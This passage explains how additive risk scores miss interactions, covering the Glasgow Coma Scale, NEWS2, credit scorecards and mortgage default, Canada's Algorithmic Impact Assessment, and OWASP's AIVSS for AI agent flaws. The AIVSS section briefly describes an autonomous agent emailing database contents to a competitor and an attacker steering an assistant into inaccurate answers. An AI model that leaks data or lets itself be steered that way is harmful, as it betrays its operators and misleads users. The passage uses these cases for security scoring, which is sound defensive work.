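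The components in the example do not interact, so a designer could fix this by using unequal points. Different death rates for the same total therefore do not prove an interaction. The three profiles with a total of 4 are the simplest case. In each, one component is one step above its minimum and the other two are at their minimum. Whatever the three death rates are, a designer can match their order by giving each of those steps its own number of points.

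To find an interaction, researchers would have to compare patients with all four combinations of speech and movement, for example to see whether some speech improves the outlook more in patients who can move than in those who cannot. An interaction is more obvious with breathing tubes, because a patient with a tube in the windpipe cannot speak even when fully conscious. The lowest speech rating therefore means much less in that patient than in one without a tube.

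The easiest fix is to record the three ratings next to the total, which preserves the information without a new formula. Estimating a separate risk for each profile would be much harder. *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* found that the scale could reliably separate injured patients in a national sample into only three broad groups, such as mild, moderate and severe. The paper advises extreme caution with death rates for individual totals. Calculating death rates for individual profiles would divide the same patients into even smaller groups.

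### One extreme value in NEWS2

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) helps hospital staff notice when a patient is getting worse. According to *Utilisation of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, it was introduced in Britain's National Health Service in 2012 to standardise how staff record vital signs and respond to them, and the current version, NEWS2, followed in 2017. The score gives 0 to 3 points for each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood carries), blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Patients receiving extra oxygen get 2 more points.

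*ChroniSense National Early Warning Score Study* lists a total of up to 4 as low risk, 5 or 6 as medium risk, and 7 or more as high risk, which calls for an emergency response. A patient with 3 points for any single sign needs urgent attention even if the total is below 5.

Without the override, normal values could hide a dangerous one. A patient who breathes 28 times a minute and is otherwise normal has a total of 3, the same as a patient with three slightly abnormal signs. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of a hospital unit for lung patients, staff were more likely to escalate care when at least one sign scored 3 than when the same total came only from milder abnormalities. The difference was statistically significant at totals of 3, 4, 5 and 7. The override may have contributed to this result, because escalation is partly the staff's decision.

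An extreme breathing rate is dangerous whatever the other signs are, so the override does not represent an interaction. Giving extreme values 5 points instead of 3 would have the same effect at the cut-off of 5, because every patient with an extreme value would reach it and no one else's total would change. But a patient with one extreme and one moderate value would go from a total of 5 to 7, which would trigger an emergency response. The override avoids this by prompting an urgent review without changing the total.

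*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* measured how many false alarms the single-sign rule adds, using a variant of NEWS for frail older patients. In a 24-bed ward that already acted on totals of 5 or more, adding the rule produced about 14 more alarms every ten days, of which 13 were false and one was a true event that the total had missed. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how serious the extra events are and what other work the alarms interrupt. A fair test would compare the rule with a lower cut-off for the total that produces the same number of alarms.

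NEWS2 also loses information about extra oxygen, because it gives every patient receiving it the same 2 points, regardless of how much they need or whether the amount is rising. The lung unit study recorded how often a set of observations led to escalation.

| Extra oxygen | Stable | Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Very high | 4.7% | 16.0% |

Separate points for the level and for a recent rise would capture most of this pattern. The two may also interact, since a rise multiplied the risk by 1.8 at low levels and by 3.4 at very high ones. But the uncertainty ranges for these ratios overlap, so it is unclear whether the effect of a rise depends on the level.

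### A second scale for oxygen

NEWS2 does include one clear interaction. Some patients, often with chronic lung disease, have type 2 respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Too much extra oxygen can make this worse, so doctors aim for a lower oxygen saturation, usually 88 to 92%. NEWS2 has a second oxygen saturation scale for these patients. The table compares the points on the two scales for patients receiving extra oxygen.

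| Oxygen saturation | Usual scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 97% | 0 | 3 |

An oxygen saturation of 90% is worse than 97% for most patients but better for those scored on NEWS2's second oxygen scale, so no single set of points can be right for both groups. The points on the second scale also depend on the oxygen supply, since 97% scores 0 if the patient is breathing ordinary air. NEWS2 handles the interaction by having staff choose the scale first and then add the points as usual.

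The second scale did not improve the prediction of deaths. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* tested how well the original NEWS and NEWS2 identified patients who would die within 24 hours. NEWS2 was no better than the original at ranking patients with confirmed type 2 respiratory failure by risk. At a cut-off of 5, it reduced staff workload by about 11%, but its sensitivity, the share of deaths it caught, fell by about 10%. At a cut-off of 7, workload fell by about 5% and sensitivity by about 14%. The original score did better for patients who were only at risk of the condition.

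The study also simulated staff using the second scale by mistake for patients who were not at risk. NEWS2 then caught slightly more deaths, but the workload could double. Having to choose between two scales therefore adds a new way to make a mistake. However, deaths within 24 hours are a poor test of one purpose of the second scale, which is to warn staff that they are giving a patient too much oxygen.

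### Simplicity at the bedside

Tired staff in a hurry have to be able to use a score, and even the three ratings of the Glasgow Coma Scale can be difficult. According to *Those who speak survive*, experienced staff use the scale fairly reliably, but other studies have found that doctors often know it poorly and disagree on the ratings. Adding up the total also takes time when an ambulance crew has to choose a hospital quickly. Using the movement rating alone would be faster, but it is the hardest of the three to assess.

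Adding terms for combinations of factors would make such disagreements more likely, and every new version of a score needs testing before hospitals can rely on it. Researchers have tested CHA2DS2-VASc in several countries because its items appear in ordinary medical records. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* reports that the many competing stroke scores perform about equally well, and that guideline writers chose CHA2DS2-VASc because it accurately identifies patients at truly low risk.

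*Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* tested several scores on patients in California and Illinois. Among patients with suspected infections, NEWS, a general score, predicted deaths and transfers to intensive care better than scores designed for infections. This fits the psychological evidence that simple sums are hard to beat on average.

The ESC describes the predictive value of stroke scores as modest and notes that trials have not shown that using them improves care. It also asks doctors to consider risk factors that CHA2DS2-VA leaves out, including cancer and chronic kidney disease. Blood tests might improve the predictions, but the ESC continues to support simple clinical tools until trials have tested the alternatives.

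Simplicity is a good reason to leave out the item for sex, because its effect is small and the ranking of patients barely changes without it. Simplicity is a weaker reason to use a single oxygen scale. On the usual scale, a patient with type 2 respiratory failure and a suitable saturation of 90% would score 3 points, and staff might respond by giving more oxygen, which could harm the patient.

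## Credit scores and mortgage default

Many lenders decide on loan applications with a scorecard, an additive score whose points they can set from the records of earlier loans. Mortgages are a good test of whether such a score can miss a danger that arises from a combination of factors, because one well-known theory holds that homeowners default only when their home is worth less than they owe and they also lose the income they need to pay.

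### Building a scorecard

The usual steps, which MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* lists in the documentation for a software package, begin with grouping. The analyst divides each characteristic into bins, such as less than one year, one to five years, and more than five years in the current job. Each bin then gets a number called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers in the bin / share of bad borrowers in the bin).

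Good borrowers are those who repaid and bad borrowers are those who defaulted. If 60% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones had no missed payments on their record, the weight of evidence for a clean record is ln(60/30) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Next, the analyst fits a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, a clean record doubles the odds of repayment. The coefficient is often lower because characteristics overlap. For example, people with clean records also tend to owe less on their credit cards.

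With binning, the points don't have to rise steadily, so a middle bin can be the riskiest. But the analyst bins each characteristic separately, so binning doesn't capture interactions between them. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, an online textbook chapter, proves that a logistic regression on weights of evidence is equivalent to an additive scorecard.

The last step converts log-odds into convenient numbers. The documentation for Toad, a software library for scorecards, gives the formula:

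score = offset + factor × ln(odds), where factor = (points to double the odds) / ln 2.

The odds are of repayment, so a higher score means a safer borrower. Suppose a lender wants 20 points to double the odds and a score of 600 to mean odds of 50 to 1. The factor is then 20/ln 2 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12.

The table works through an invented applicant on this scale.

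| Item | Odds of repayment | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 25 to 1 | 580 |
| No missed payments | × 2 | +20 |
| Less than a year in current job | × 0.7 | −10 |
| Uses most of their credit limit | × 0.5 | −20 |
| Total | 17.5 to 1 | 570 |

Odds of 17.5 to 1 mean a 5.4% chance of default. If the lender requires at least 580 points, it will turn this applicant down.

This scorecard deducts 10 points from every applicant who has a new job. It therefore cannot account for the possibility that a new job matters much more for people who have nearly reached their credit limit, since they have less to fall back on if the job ends.

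### Separate scorecards and joint grids

Lenders can represent such combinations by splitting borrowers into groups and building a scorecard for each. Suppose a recent application for another loan is a serious warning sign in someone with a short credit history but means little in someone with a long one. It might lower the score by 30 points on the scorecard for short histories and by 5 on the one for long histories, while a single scorecard would have to use the same number for both. NEWS2 similarly has two oxygen scales for different groups of patients.

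Separate scorecards let the effect of every characteristic differ by group. The lender can use the scaling formula to keep the totals comparable, for example by making 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1 on both scorecards. But each scorecard is based on fewer past defaults. Mortgage insurers use a similar split when they calculate how much capital to hold. Fannie Mae's July guidance to them (2026) has separate tables for loans of different ages, payment records and purposes.

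Another way is to give points or prices to pairs of values in a grid. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, takes a one-off charge, set as a percentage of the loan. The percentage depends jointly on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). The table shows some of the charges for home-purchase loans of more than 15 years, from Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026). It uses the FICO score, a common US credit score.

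| FICO score | Loan-to-value 60–70% | 70–75% | 75–80% | Over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740–759 | 0.125% | 0.375% | 0.875% | 0.500% |
| 640–659 | 1.125% | 1.500% | 2.250% | 1.500% |
| 639 or lower | 1.500% | 2.125% | 2.750% | 1.750% |

A borrower with a credit score of 740–759 and a loan-to-value ratio of 60–70% pays a charge of 0.125%. Raising the ratio to 75–80% adds 0.75 percentage points, and lowering the score to 640–659 adds 1 point. If the effects were additive, a borrower with both would pay 1.875%. The actual charge is 2.25%, and the extra 0.375 points are the interaction between the two factors.

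Multiplying the two effects matches the actual charge much less closely than adding them. The higher ratio multiplies the charge by 7 and the lower score multiplies it by 9, so the combined charge would be 7.875%. The actual combined charge is higher than addition predicts but far lower than multiplication predicts.

A change of scale might remove that interaction, but other cells show a reversal that no additive score can reproduce. A borrower with a score of 740–759 pays more at a loan-to-value ratio over 95% than at 70–75%, while a borrower with a score of 639 or lower pays less.

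Mortgage insurance probably explains much of the reversal. Borrowers usually need insurance when the loan-to-value ratio is above 80%, and the insurer then bears part of any loss. Because these charges are prices, the reversal does not show that people with poor credit are safer with a smaller deposit.

The charge also depends on the purpose of the loan. Some owners replace their mortgage with a larger one and take the difference in cash. Compared with a purchase, this adds 0.875 points to the charge for a borrower with a credit score of 740–759 and a loan-to-value ratio of 60–70%, but 2.375 points for one with a score of 639 or lower and a ratio of 75–80%. Because the increase varies with the score and ratio, Fannie Mae has a separate grid for these loans.

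For most other features, the company adds a separate charge. At a ratio of 75–80%, a second home adds 3.375 points whatever the borrower's credit score, and a building with two to four homes adds another 0.625. The list for purchases has nine such features. Pricing every combination of them jointly with the 81 cells of the main grid would require up to 41,472 prices, many of them for loans that hardly anyone takes out.

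The grid has no charge based on the share of income a borrower spends on debt payments. Fannie Mae announced one in January 2023 but withdrew it in May, before it took effect. The grid's charges therefore reflect how close a borrower is to owing more than the home is worth, but they do not directly reflect how easily a fall in income would leave the borrower unable to pay.

### Three theories of default

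Under the double-trigger theory, neither negative equity (owing more than the home is worth) nor a loss of income is enough on its own to cause default. A homeowner who loses a job but has equity can sell the home and repay the loan, while one with negative equity who still has an income can keep making payments.

Two rival theories each attribute mortgage default to a single trigger. In a strategic default, the owner could pay but walks away because the home is a bad investment. In a cash-flow default, the owner stops paying because of a misfortune that economists call a life event, such as job loss, illness or divorce, regardless of what the home is worth.

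| Type of borrower | Life event only | Negative equity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | pays | defaults | defaults |
| Cash-flow | defaults | pays | defaults |
| Double-trigger | pays | pays | defaults |

All three types default when both conditions hold, so a lender cannot tell the type of an underwater borrower who has lost a job and stopped paying. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened with only one trigger, but mortgage records contain very little about life events.

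### How Ganong and Noel separated the types

*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) makes up for the missing records by using data on 3.2 million mortgages from Chase, a US bank, linked to the borrowers' current accounts. The accounts showed how income changed before a default. The study counts a borrower as in default after three missed payments.

Income is only a rough sign of a life event, since a divorce or a large medical bill may not affect it. Ganong and Noel therefore used defaulters with positive equity as a benchmark. These borrowers had no reason to walk away from a home worth more than the loan, so the researchers assumed that life events had caused all their defaults. If underwater defaulters had suffered the same average fall in income, life events must have been necessary for their defaults too.

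The falls were almost the same. In the three months around default, monthly income was down from a year earlier by 92.8% of a mortgage payment for defaulters with positive equity and by 87.1% for underwater defaulters. Among all underwater borrowers, most of whom kept paying, it was down by only 0.9%. The share of underwater defaults that needed a life event is therefore

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94%.

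The other 6% are strategic defaults.

The second step was to estimate how many underwater defaults would not have happened without negative equity. Ganong and Noel used the fact that house prices swing more in some cities than in others when regional prices change. Simply comparing borrowers with and without negative equity would be misleading, because a local recession can put people out of work and lower house prices at the same time. The study also controlled for local industries and for how strongly local employment follows the regional economy.

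One estimate is that negative equity raises the rate of default by 43%. Without it, underwater borrowers would have defaulted at 1/1.43, or about 70%, of the actual rate, so about 30% of their defaults depended on negative equity.

Life events were necessary for 94% of underwater defaults, and negative equity was necessary for 30%. These figures add up to 124% because defaults that needed both triggers are counted twice, so double-trigger defaults made up 24% of the total.

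| Cause | Share of underwater defaults |
|---|---|
| Life event alone | 70% |
| Both together | 24% |
| Negative equity alone | 6% |

### How far the double-trigger theory holds

The double-trigger theory fails as a general account of default. Only about a quarter of underwater defaults needed both triggers, and many defaulters were not underwater. Ganong and Noel's main sample had 86,693 defaults with positive equity and 52,519 with negative equity. If 24% of the negative-equity defaults needed both triggers, those cases make up about 9% of all defaults in the sample.

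But the theory does describe a real group of borrowers, who are easy to overlook in average default rates. Suppose one in five underwater borrowers has a life event in a given year and 10% of underwater borrowers default. Ganong and Noel's shares would then give the following risks.

| | No life event | Life event |
|---|---|---|
| Positive equity | 0% | 35% |
| Negative equity | 0.6% | 47.6% |

Negative equity raises default risk by 0.6 percentage points for borrowers without a life event and by 12.6 percentage points for those with one. The difference of 12 percentage points is the interaction on the risk scale, and it equals the share of borrowers who would default only if both happened. An additive score could still rank the four groups correctly, for example by giving 5 points for a life event and 1 for negative equity. Some individual borrowers are in danger only from the combination,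 but for the group as a whole a life event is dangerous by itself.

The 6% figure for strategic default is much lower than earlier estimates of 30 to 70%. Some earlier researchers called a default strategic if the household could have paid without cutting its spending. In survey data, 39% of underwater defaulters met that test, but so did 37% of defaulters with positive equity, who had no strategic motive. The test mostly picked up errors in measuring income and spending.

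A survey that asked defaulters for their reasons supports the low figure. *What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) studied about 1,400 US borrowers who had fallen at least 90 days behind, mostly between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 92% reported concerns or difficulties about paying, and nearly all of that group named at least one cause from a list that included job loss, divorce, illness and unexpected expenses. Low estimates that about 4% of all the defaults were strategic. Credit records showed that underwater defaulters had fallen behind on other debts about as often as defaulters with positive equity, which is some evidence that they were not inventing misfortunes to avoid blame.

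The split between cash-flow and double-trigger defaults is less certain. Ganong and Noel put the cash-flow share at 86 to 88% for retired people, whose incomes depend less on the local economy. For a type of adjustable-rate mortgage popular with more sophisticated borrowers, they estimated 50% from another study's results. If strategic defaults stayed at 6%, the double-trigger share would be about 6 to 8% for the first group and about 44% for the second.

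It also matters whether the outcome being predicted is missed payments or foreclosure. Low calculated that, after selling costs, 35% of borrowers who had fallen 90 days behind would have lost money by selling their home and repaying the loan, compared with 52% of those who had lost their home to foreclosure. Negative equity may be more common at foreclosure because owners with equity can sometimes sell first. Even so, nearly half of the foreclosed owners appeared to have enough equity to sell without a loss.

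A lender scores an application before either trigger has happened. The loan-to-value ratio shows only how far prices would have to fall to leave the borrower underwater. At a ratio of 95%, a fall of just over 5% is enough, while at 70% it takes just over 30%. Job losses and falling prices also tend to occur in the same recession, so a lender who treated them as independent would underestimate how often both affect the same borrower.

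### Risk layering before 2008

Lenders use the term "risk layering" for loans with several risky features at once, such as a low credit score, a high loan-to-value ratio and little proof of income. It became a popular explanation when many subprime mortgages (loans with a high risk of default) defaulted soon after lenders made them in 2006. *Risk-Layering Caused Defaults in Recent Vintage Subprime MBS Despite Higher Credit Scores* (Inside Mortgage Finance, April 2007) reported that, according to an analysis by the rating agency Fitch, credit scores had become less useful for predicting defaults on recent subprime loans.

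Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2008) tested this and other explanations in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, using data on about half of all US subprime mortgages from 2001 to 2007. Some of the layered risks had indeed increased.

| Average for new subprime loans | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| FICO score | 601 | 618 |
| Loan-to-value ratio, all loans on the home | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38.0% | 41.1% |
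| Loans with full documentation | 76.5% | 62.3% |

Credit scores had improved, while the other three measures had worsened. These measures were good at predicting which loans would go bad, but they had changed too little to explain why so many more did. For example, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) in the debt-to-income ratio multiplied the odds of falling behind by 1.14. The ratio's 2006 average was only 0.2 standard deviations above its earlier level, which multiplies the odds by about 1.03.

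Weak house price growth after the loans were made had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of falling behind by about 1.24 for loans from 2006 and 1.39 for loans from 2007. No other variable in the model contributed much to the crisis.

Averages alone cannot rule out risk layering. If 30% of loans have a high loan-to-value ratio and 30% have little documentation, anywhere from none to 30% could have both, and a lender could increase the overlap without changing either average. Demyanyk and Van Hemert therefore also fitted models with interactions between loan features, including one between a high loan-to-value ratio and a low credit score, and their main results did not change.

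House prices don't explain everything either. After adjusting for prices, unemployment and all the recorded features, Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that loans still became worse every year from 2001 to 2007, so something the data did not capture was also going wrong. In *A Quarter Century of Mortgage Risk*, Davis, Larson and colleagues (2023) trace the rise in risk to the 1990s and doubt explanations that focus on borrowers with low credit scores.

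False information may partly explain this. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, studied loans from a large US mortgage bank and concluded that borrowers had falsified information on loans with little documentation. On such loans, a good debt-to-income ratio may only mean that the borrower exaggerated their income. So the points for income should depend on whether anyone checked it, much as the speech rating on the Glasgow Coma Scale depends on whether the patient has a breathing tube.

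In Demyanyk and Van Hemert's data, the effect of the loan-to-value ratio changed most clearly. Borrowers with high ratios were riskier in 2006 and 2007 than similar borrowers had been in 2001. One likely reason is that a small deposit does little harm while house prices are rising, because the borrower soon gains equity or can sell at a profit. A scorecard fitted to years of rising prices would give a high ratio too few risk points, because the data would include few borrowers with small deposits whose homes had lost value. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that strong price growth from 2003 to 2005 hid the risk of subprime loans, although an analyst who adjusted for prices could have seen the decline in loan quality by the end of 2005.

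### What a more flexible model could gain

Machine-learning methods such as decision trees can find combinations of risk factors that no analyst specified in advance. The benefit to a lender depends on whether it uses the model to rank borrowers or to set prices. In a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 loans, a fifth of borrowers have a high loan-to-value ratio and, independently, a fifth have a low credit score. The last column shows the estimates from a logistic regression without an interaction term.

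| Borrowers | Number | Actual default rate | Scorecard's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 6,400 | 1% | 0.8% |
| High loan-to-value ratio only | 1,600 | 2% | 2.6% |
| Low credit score only | 1,600 | 4% | 4.6% |
| Both features | 400 | 16% | 13.4% |

A model that included the interaction would get all four rates right, but it would rank the groups in the same order as the scorecard, so a benchmark that measured only ranking would show no gain. A lender that turned down the riskiest 4% of applicants would also gain nothing, because both models would pick the same 400 people.

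If each default costs 40% of the loan, lenders lose an average of 6.4% of the amount they lend to borrowers with both features. The scorecard implies a loss of 5.4%, so a lender that used it to set prices would undercharge these borrowers by one percentage point of the loan and overcharge borrowers with only one of the features.

*Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* accepts that better models exist but defends scorecards because staff can check the points for every bin, the calculation is fast and cheap to run, and a lender can easily explain to rejected applicants where they lost points. Adding a single known combination to a scorecard preserves most of these advantages. In the invented portfolio, a scorecard refitted with a further deduction of about 24 points for borrowers with both features would predict all four default rates exactly.

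## Points systems for AI in Canadian government and in agent security

Lenders can check a scorecard against millions of past loans. Governments and companies have far fewer records of harm from AI systems, so people who design AI risk tools mostly set the points by judgement. Canada's federal government uses one such tool to decide how much oversight to require for systems that help make decisions about people. Security specialists have designed another for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, such as email or databases.

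### How Canada scores automated decisions

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports administrative decisions about clients. They fill it in when design begins and again before the software goes into use, then publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists assessments of systems such as an AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases and a tool that sorts visa applications from abroad.

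Officials using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* answer 65 questions about risk, and their answers add points in six areas.

| Area | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | reasons for automating, vulnerable clients | 10 | 22 |
| System | capabilities, who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | whether staff can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
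| Decision | the type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | personal information, security classification | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, privacy protection and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 62 of these points (80%) deducts 15% from the system's risk score, while one that earns fewer deducts nothing. For a system with 95 risk points, the deduction lowers the score from 56% of the maximum to 48%, which puts the system in a lower level.

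The 15% deduction for mitigation also lets strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. A department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 mitigation points and qualify for it. The deduction applies to the whole score, whichever risks the measures address, so good privacy protection can help lower the rating of a system whose main danger is an irreversible wrong decision.

The final percentage determines which of four impact levels applies. The table shows the levels alongside the review requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

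| Level | Score | Official description | Outside experts to consult | Contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | little to no impact | none | no |
| II | 26–50% | moderate | at least one | no |
| III | 51–75% | high | at least one | yes |
| IV | 76–100% | very high | at least two | yes |

Higher levels also require more human involvement in decisions. At Level I, a system may decide without direct human involvement, and departments do not have to notify clients or train staff. At every level, departments must still seek legal advice, test the system, monitor outcomes and give clients a way to challenge a decision.

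### High impact with a moderate score

A system with full marks for impact (52 points) and decision (8 points) scores 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II, "moderate". Full marks for the project area would raise it to 82 points, or 49%, which is still Level II. A system with full marks for data, system and algorithm scores 87 points, or 51%, which puts it at Level III even with no points for impact.

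These extreme profiles are unlikely because the questions overlap. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed questionnaire, shows the points for each answer in version 0.10.0. The project area includes questions on whether the stakes are very high and whether clients are particularly vulnerable, so a system with a severe impact will usually score points there too. A serious decision about a person also normally uses personal information, which adds points for data.

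A less extreme profile could still occur. In that questionnaire, a system that uses personal information to make decisions about the same people gets at least 6 points for data. In this case, the data's security classification, who controls the data and who collected them add another 4 points in total. Taking data from several sources and connecting to other IT systems add 4 points each. The table applies these values to a hypothetical system that gets the maximum points for impact and decision, half the maximum for project, and none for system or algorithm.

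| | One data source, no connections | Several sources, connected to other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and decision | 60 | 60 |
| Project | 11 | 11 |
| Data | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 81 (48%) | 89 (53%) |
| Level | II | III |

Both versions could do the same harm to the people they assess, but two answers about data connections determine which level applies. The calculation assumes that the current questionnaire gives these answers the same points. It also assumes a very simple algorithm can get the maximum impact score, although some impact points are for decisions that require judgement, which simple software rarely makes.

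Different weights would fix this particular problem. If the designers raised the combined maximum for impact and decision from 60 to 112 points and changed nothing else, full marks in those two areas would reach 51% of the new total. An override would be simpler. For example, the government could place any system that might do severe and irreversible harm at Level III or above, whatever its total score, without changing the scores of other systems.

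### What the published assessments show

Employment and Social Development Canada completed the questionnaire for a model that predicts whether recalculating an unemployment benefit claim would change the payment. Staff can then close claims if the model predicts no change. The model scored 30 points and was rated Level I.

| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Data | 18 |
| Impact | 9 |
| Project | 2 |
| Decision | 1 |

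Five of the 9 impact points came from answering "little to no impact" to five questions, because even the lowest answer earns a point. Using several data sources and connecting to other systems added 8 points, nearly as many as impact did. Most of the total therefore reflected how the model handles data rather than what it might do to claimants.

The assessment has no scored question on how many people the system affects. The programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the worst outcome the department describes is that someone entitled to a higher benefit does not get it. Such an error may be small for one claimant but add up to a large loss across a programme. The department's safeguards include random manual checks of claims for which the model predicts no change.

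Two of the answers also appear to contradict each other. The department reported that the model would interface with other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. It also reported that the information stayed within a closed system with no connections to other systems, which added a mitigation point. A careful reader could notice such a conflict, but adding up the answers does not reveal it.

Expert reviewers must check the answers before they examine the rest of a project, but only projects at Level II or higher need a reviewer. If wrong answers put a project at Level I, it avoids the review most likely to catch them, although privacy officials must still check every assessment before publication. The Treasury Board Secretariat also tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so missing information can make a system look safer.

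Points are hard to compare across versions of the questionnaire. An earlier assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, apparently of the same benefits model, gave it 27 points but put it at Level II. If both versions used today's percentage bands, the maximum score must have been below 108 points in the older version and at least about 118 in the newer one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier edition.

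In another assessment, which the Government of Canada published for its procurement department, the deduction for mitigation measures lowered the system's score from 54 risk points to 46, which is Level II.

### The government's reasons

*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on the tool's design, argues that impact assessments in general support informed decisions, help institutions comply with the law, build public confidence if the process is open, and provide evidence of due diligence. None of these benefits requires the total score to predict harm accurately. A department that has to answer questions about reversibility, privacy and appeals may improve its system whatever the score.

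The government also wants the requirements to be proportionate, so that a minor tool does not need the same review as one that decides who may enter the country. Sorting total scores into four levels does this with little effort, and anyone can check the sum in a published assessment. These are good reasons for a common questionnaire and a simple scale, but weaker reasons for letting the total alone determine the level, since an override for severe harm would be just as easy to check.

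The scoring may well change again. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the government has revised the criteria, requirements and scoring method since the rules took effect in April 2019, and the responsible team calls the tool a work in progress.

### Ten traits of an AI agent

The security harm an AI agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a list of the main risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in the 2026 list. Excessive agency means giving a system more freedom or permissions than it needs.

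OWASP also has a scoring system, AIVSS, for flaws in AI agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts with the flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software vulnerabilities, and raises it based on the agent's characteristics.

The assessor rates ten traits as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full):

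- autonomy, or acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of context from the agent's surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity, or decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identity or permissions
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

OWASP gives all ten traits equal weight and combines them with the base severity as follows:

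uplift = (10 − base severity) × (sum of traits / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base severity + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

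The table compares two invented agents, each with a flaw of base severity 5.0, the default multiplier and no mitigation.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Traits rated 1 | autonomy, tools, natural language | context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, other agents |
| All other traits | 0 | 0 |
| Uplift | 5 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 1.455 | 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91 |
| Score | 6.5, medium | 7.9, high |

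Agent A can follow written instructions and use powerful tools without human approval. Agent B needs a person to approve every action and has at most read-only tools. Yet agent B scores higher because it has more traits.

Giving both flaws the same base severity is a simplification, because a flaw in an agent with powerful tools can usually do more damage, which should raise its base severity. Agent A would need a base severity of 7.0 to match agent B's score of 7.9. An assessor also rates each flaw separately and can give 0 to any trait that doesn't matter to that flaw. A flaw that leads an agent to misuse its tools would be very unlikely to arise in an agent that has none.

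Even so, OWASP's document has a table, which the formula doesn't use, of the traits that matter most for each kind of risk. For tool misuse, these are autonomy, tools and natural language, the three traits that agent A has. If the formula averaged only those three for tool misuse, agent A would score 9.9 and agent B 5.0. Each kind of risk would then have its own scorecard, much as lenders use separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers.

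In a similar example from OWASP, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant tools and only limited autonomy, and the flaw's base severity is 2.1. But the assistant's other traits raise the total to 6.5 out of 10, so the final score is 7.1, or high. OWASP considers this a strength of the method because it draws attention to how the organisation set up the agent as well as to the technical flaw.

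### Why the formula has no room for combinations

OWASP describes agent traits as force multipliers, but the formula does not simply multiply severity by them. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, it can be rewritten as

10 − score = (10 − base severity) × (1 − 0.097 × sum of traits).

Each full trait therefore closes 9.7% of the original gap between the base severity and 10. It adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a base severity of 2.1 but only 0.06 to one at 9.4. The traits add the least to flaws that are already severe, mainly because the scale stops at 10.

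On a logarithmic scale, the formula is additive, with one term for base severity and one for the traits. It has no term for any particular combination of traits. Tools and autonomy together raise the score exactly as much as opacity and memory together.

OWASP illustrates the need for AIVSS with a database flaw of severity 8.0. It considers the flaw critical in an autonomous agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. But an agent with full ratings for autonomy, tools and natural language, and 0 for every other trait, would score only 8.6, which is high but not critical. The trait ratings would have to total at least 5 for the score to reach 9.0, the threshold for critical.

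The formula also narrows the range of scores. The ten worked examples have base severities from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are critical. OWASP tells users to compare severity bands instead of decimals and not to average scores across flaws, because the scores are ordinal. But the formula itself averages ordinal values when it divides the sum of ten ratings by 10.

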